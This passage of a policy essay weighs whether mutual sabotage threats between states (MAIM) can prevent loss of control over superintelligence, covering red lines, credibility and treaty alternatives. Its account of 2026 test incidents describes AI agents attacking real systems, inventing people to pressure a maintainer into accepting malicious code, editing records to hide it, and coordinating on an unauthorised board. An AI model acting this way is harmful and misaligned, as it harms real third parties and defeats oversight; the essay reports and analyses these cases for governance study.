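| 60% | no threat needed | no threat needed | no threat needed | no threat needed |

These figures are hard to meet with covert sabotage, which may only delay a project. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend could also weaken deterrence. If better protection reduced the success rate of sabotage to 50 per cent, racing would be worth 60 to leaders who put the risk at 20 per cent, and the original threat would no longer deter them.

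Threats may also help states reach the verified agreements that Hendrycks and Khoja ultimately want. Wary governments will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in, since its rivals may otherwise assume the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project's code and report only whether it complies, without revealing secrets. States might also build joint off-switches. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a recursion could eventually go ahead slowly under international supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits.

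Delaney roughly estimates how likely the first stage is by splitting the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 per cent. The claims are all about governments, and none requires an AI to respond to threats. But Delaney also notes that the value of a successful slowdown depends on whether researchers solve alignment in the extra time.

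The reply therefore refutes the broad objection that MAIM cannot reduce the danger of a misaligned superintelligence because such a system cannot be deterred. If a threat keeps a government from starting a recursion, it also prevents any escape that the recursion would have caused. The narrower claim that deterrence offers no protection once a superintelligence has escaped still stands, and MAIM's defenders have little reason to dispute it. How much protection MAIM offers before an escape depends on how many of the possible paths to one require a decision that a rival can foresee and a threat can deter a government from making.

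## Which loss-of-control risks remain if states deter one another?

Deterring states helps only if the threats work before anyone loses control of an AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that humans could stop an AI only before it became a hostile superintelligence. MAIM therefore leaves a risk of disaster where a threat would come too late, where leaders would not believe it, or where no government has made a decision that a rival could try to change.

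### How late the red line comes

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the red line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing research without humans. MIRI objects that this is the last possible point at which a rival could react. By then the AIs can do all of the research themselves, and very little may separate a use that everyone tolerates, such as AIs writing software on their own, from a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja take David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay, to fear that AIs improving AIs could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections range from months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time.

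Nobody has seen a recursion, so neither side can prove its estimate. But a rival would need time to detect one and respond. Suppose its spies need six weeks to confirm that a recursion has begun, its leaders need two weeks to decide, and each rung of the escalation ladder takes two weeks to try. If the recursion lasts a year, the rival can work through the whole ladder. If it lasts three months, the rival has time for two rungs, and if it lasts one month, the rival is still gathering evidence when it ends. A fast recursion would therefore make MAIM less reliable. It would also make MAIM more dangerous, because a government that expected a short recursion would have to begin with the most violent options or attack before anyone had crossed the red line.

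A state can also approach the red line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. MIRI expects the speedup that AI gives AI researchers to grow smoothly, so no single step need look alarming. A laboratory's agents might be able to complete a quarter of its research tasks without help in March and half by October. A rival would look absurd if it threatened war over a further rise from 50 to 55 per cent.

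Steady progress on single tasks could still bring a sudden change in what agents can do alone. If a project consists of ten tasks and fails when any one of them fails, agents with a 50 per cent success rate on each task would complete about one project in 1,000. At 90 per cent they would complete about a third, and at 99 per cent about nine in ten. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can try again and people can correct them. But most of the change from assistant to independent researcher might come in the last few percentage points of the success rate, after rivals had grown used to seeing it rise.

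Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. The comparison is limited because a recursion takes place inside a data centre and is harder to notice than a blackout. MIRI adds that a model's abilities can grow considerably after training, in ways that even its developers do not foresee, and a foreign government has to judge them from a distance.

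Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a threat tied to a red line nobody can see is a poor way to obtain the inspections that would make the line visible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if waiting for a recursion proved too late, the same inspections would let states agree on earlier triggers. That would largely solve the timing problem, but only once rivals let inspectors in. For now, outsiders depend partly on what companies choose to publish, and a government that feared sabotage might tell its companies to publish less.

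### Leaders who do not believe the threat

MAIM also works only if the major powers share certain beliefs. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says every major power would have to be confident that at least one other power takes superintelligence seriously, that a rival will escalate to stop any attempt to build it, and that this escalation will either succeed or end in total war. He thinks one of the main ways MAIM could fail is if the threat is real but nobody believes it. North Korea went ahead with its nuclear weapons because it guessed, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

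Fairly small doubts are enough to cause this failure. In the earlier example, leaders who put the risk of losing control at 20 per cent held back only if they thought sabotage had a better than 75 per cent chance of stopping them. If they think a rival is 90 per cent likely to notice the project in time, 90 per cent likely to dare to attack if it notices, and 90 per cent likely to succeed if it attacks, the overall chance of being stopped is 73 per cent, so they race.

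Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little persuading. Agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it, and many American analysts understand what is at stake. Norms can also change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930. These points make it likely that states will have the means of sabotage ready, but they are weaker evidence that a president would use them against a nuclear-armed country whose companies say they are building commercial software.

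*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. According to the paper, it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, though either might if the rival's AIs were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. This makes the timing problem worse, because the evidence most likely to convince a sceptical leader would arrive when there was least time to act on it.

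MAIM requires leaders to believe that superintelligence is possible and close, but not that it might be misaligned. Belief in the danger seems to be growing. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and they find signs that people expect worse consequences from losing control than they used to. But a leader can be convinced of AI's power without worrying much about its risks. President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who thinks this way might readily threaten a Chinese project but see no reason to slow an American one.

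Fear of the technology does not guarantee restraint either. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which the United States and China both know the technology is unsafe but race anyway because each fears the other more.

### Losing control without a race between states

Even perfect deterrence between governments would leave companies competing with one another. Mowshowitz points out that companies as well as countries have a motive to gamble on a recursion, and that some people would welcome a loss of control. MIRI thinks governments may let their companies continue because they fear that any interference would spoil their chance of winning. Another risk is what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If many developers can each act alone and disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody. *Superintelligence and the Triple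 Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at human-level general AI, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Threatening a government with sabotage restrains its companies only as well as the government regulates them. A defender of MAIM can fairly reply that the threat gives the government a strong reason to control its companies, but a government that wants to restrain them may not know what they are doing.

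Sometimes the companies do not know what their AI agents are doing either. In the summer of 2026, three organisations found that AI agents they were testing had attacked real targets. The agents were not superintelligent and were trying to solve the exercises their testers had set. The incidents are relevant to deterrence because they happened without any government deciding to take a risk.

The most detailed account is the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press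 its maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts.

AISI stresses that it had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some of the exercises were faulty and could lead an agent to conclude wrongly that no legitimate solution existed, but agents misbehaved in some of the sound exercises too. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The behaviour had gone on for about three days when the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic, and the team shut everything down within an hour.

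It is unclear how far the agents understood that their targets were real, and the institute's first analysis was mixed. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive anyone or not to. The institute thinks the deception was a by-product of trying to finish a hard exercise.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into systems belonging to three organisations after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment online. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs (Defense One, 2026). The models had been told they would have no real internet access, so they assumed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. The intrusions therefore look more like a mistake than defiance, but that made no difference to the people whose systems the models entered.

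In the much larger OpenAI case, agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people at first believed one or two agents were involved. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later counted about 700 over six days in July. About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. If outsiders could mistake hundreds of agents for one or two after the attack became public, a foreign intelligence service might struggle to assess a deliberately concealed project.

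Threats from Beijing would have done little to prevent these incidents, since nobody in Washington or London had chosen to cause them. Guarding model weights against theft and tracking chips would not have helped much either, because no terrorist or smuggler was involved. The relevant part of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper is a less famous passage in the nonproliferation chapter, which recommends containing and monitoring AI systems by cutting them off from outside networks, limiting their hacking abilities and watching for signs of deception.

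Defenders can fairly answer that accidents with weak systems are survivable. People cleaned up after these agents, and if MAIM prevents a recursion, it also prevents the sudden appearance of agents too capable for anyone to clean up after. But MAIM tolerates slower development under human supervision, and the resulting systems will keep improving. At some level of ability, one badly configured test could cause an accident that people couldn't clean up, and nobody knows whether AI will reach that level before or after it can do its own research.

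MAIM might make accidents harder to learn from. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed what had happened. If rivals treated an escaped agent as a sign that a country was losing control, and therefore as grounds for sabotage, that country's companies would have a strong reason to keep quiet. States could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance not to punish honest reports.

### What the delay is for

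Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They want it to give way to a slow, jointly supervised recursion once states have improved verification and grown richer from ordinary AI. So the plan ends with humanity building a superintelligence that its makers still have to control.

The paper says that losing control would be "highly likely and the default" if people began a full-speed recursion with the best existing safeguards. It calls controlling a recursion a "wicked" problem, a term from planning theory for problems that are hard to define, change with each attempted solution and cannot be fully tested in advance. Developers cannot test the later stages without risking the disaster they want to avoid. Safeguards would also have to improve as fast as the AIs, so AIs would have to do much of the work on them. Joint supervision would help mainly by removing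 the pressure to hurry, which would give people time to inspect each generation of AIs before it built the next.

It is uncertain how long sabotage would delay a project. Developers keep copies of their models and can restart from the last good one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued more slowly. Mowshowitz doubts that a few months' delay is worth much. Successful deterrence would cause a longer delay, because the developer would not have started the project and would have no saved model to resume from.

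Whether waiting makes people safer depends on what they do with the time. Suppose a standoff prevents recursions but leaves a 2 per cent chance each year of a loss of control that threats do not deter. Over ten years, that adds up to about 18 per cent. If researchers use the decade well and the supervised recursion at the end carries a 5 per cent risk, the total is about 22 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a reckless recursion today. If they learn nothing and the risk at the end is still 60 per cent, the total is about 67 per cent, so waiting has slightly increased the risk.

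*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that apparent success in aligning AI could lead to complacency, just as decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will never fail. It argues that joint safety research is more promising and might work even if arms control fails, because whoever deployed a superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to align it.

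### Remedies that start earlier

The main alternatives to MAIM also work by influencing people. Neither a treaty nor a threat of sabotage could deter an escaped superintelligence, so the original objection gives no reason to prefer one to the other. To improve on MAIM, an alternative has to be better at preventing an escape, either by taking effect sooner or by covering decisions that rival states cannot influence.

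MIRI would move the red line back to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can find a chip factory much more easily than they can judge what a model is capable of, and a state caught at this stage would still be years from superintelligence. This largely resolves the worry about timing. The earlier red line also covers companies, and it prevents some accidents by stopping people from building the systems they might mishandle. However, states would give up many of the benefits of advanced AI, and a threat against every large data centre may be harder to believe than a threat against one reckless project. In the long run, better algorithms could let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware, which neither MIRI's red line nor the present form of MAIM would cover.

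Treaties could impose the same limits by consent. Barnett and Scher, also of MIRI, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) for building the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous AI development worldwide, and then halting it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's book alongside a draft treaty that would forbid its members to develop superintelligence and require them to stop anyone in their territory from doing so. The treaty would also ban work that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows which advance will be the last step. These rules would cover the company rivalry and gradual progress that MAIM would miss.

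Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and states will break a treaty that nobody can verify or enforce. The draft treaty partly answers this objection by requiring members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries that don't join. The two camps are closer in practice than they sound, since the treaty needs something like MAIM to deal with outsiders and MAIM won't last without something like the treaty.

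In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a milder proposal. He called on companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Such rules could let a government block risky training, or make a company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each wait lasted 60 days, five of them would add 300 days to a recursion, which would do much to address the fear that a recursion could finish in weeks. But an American law would not bind Chinese companies.

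States or companies could also agree on limits on AI capabilities, and let developers pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. A numerical limit that rivals could check would give MAIM the clear red line it lacks. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

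A few measures would act on the AI itself. Alignment research is meant to change a system's goals, and containment limits what it can reach. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation. This proposal is aimed at smugglers, but the chips would also stop working for a runaway AI unless it could forge the authorisation or persuade someone to grant it.
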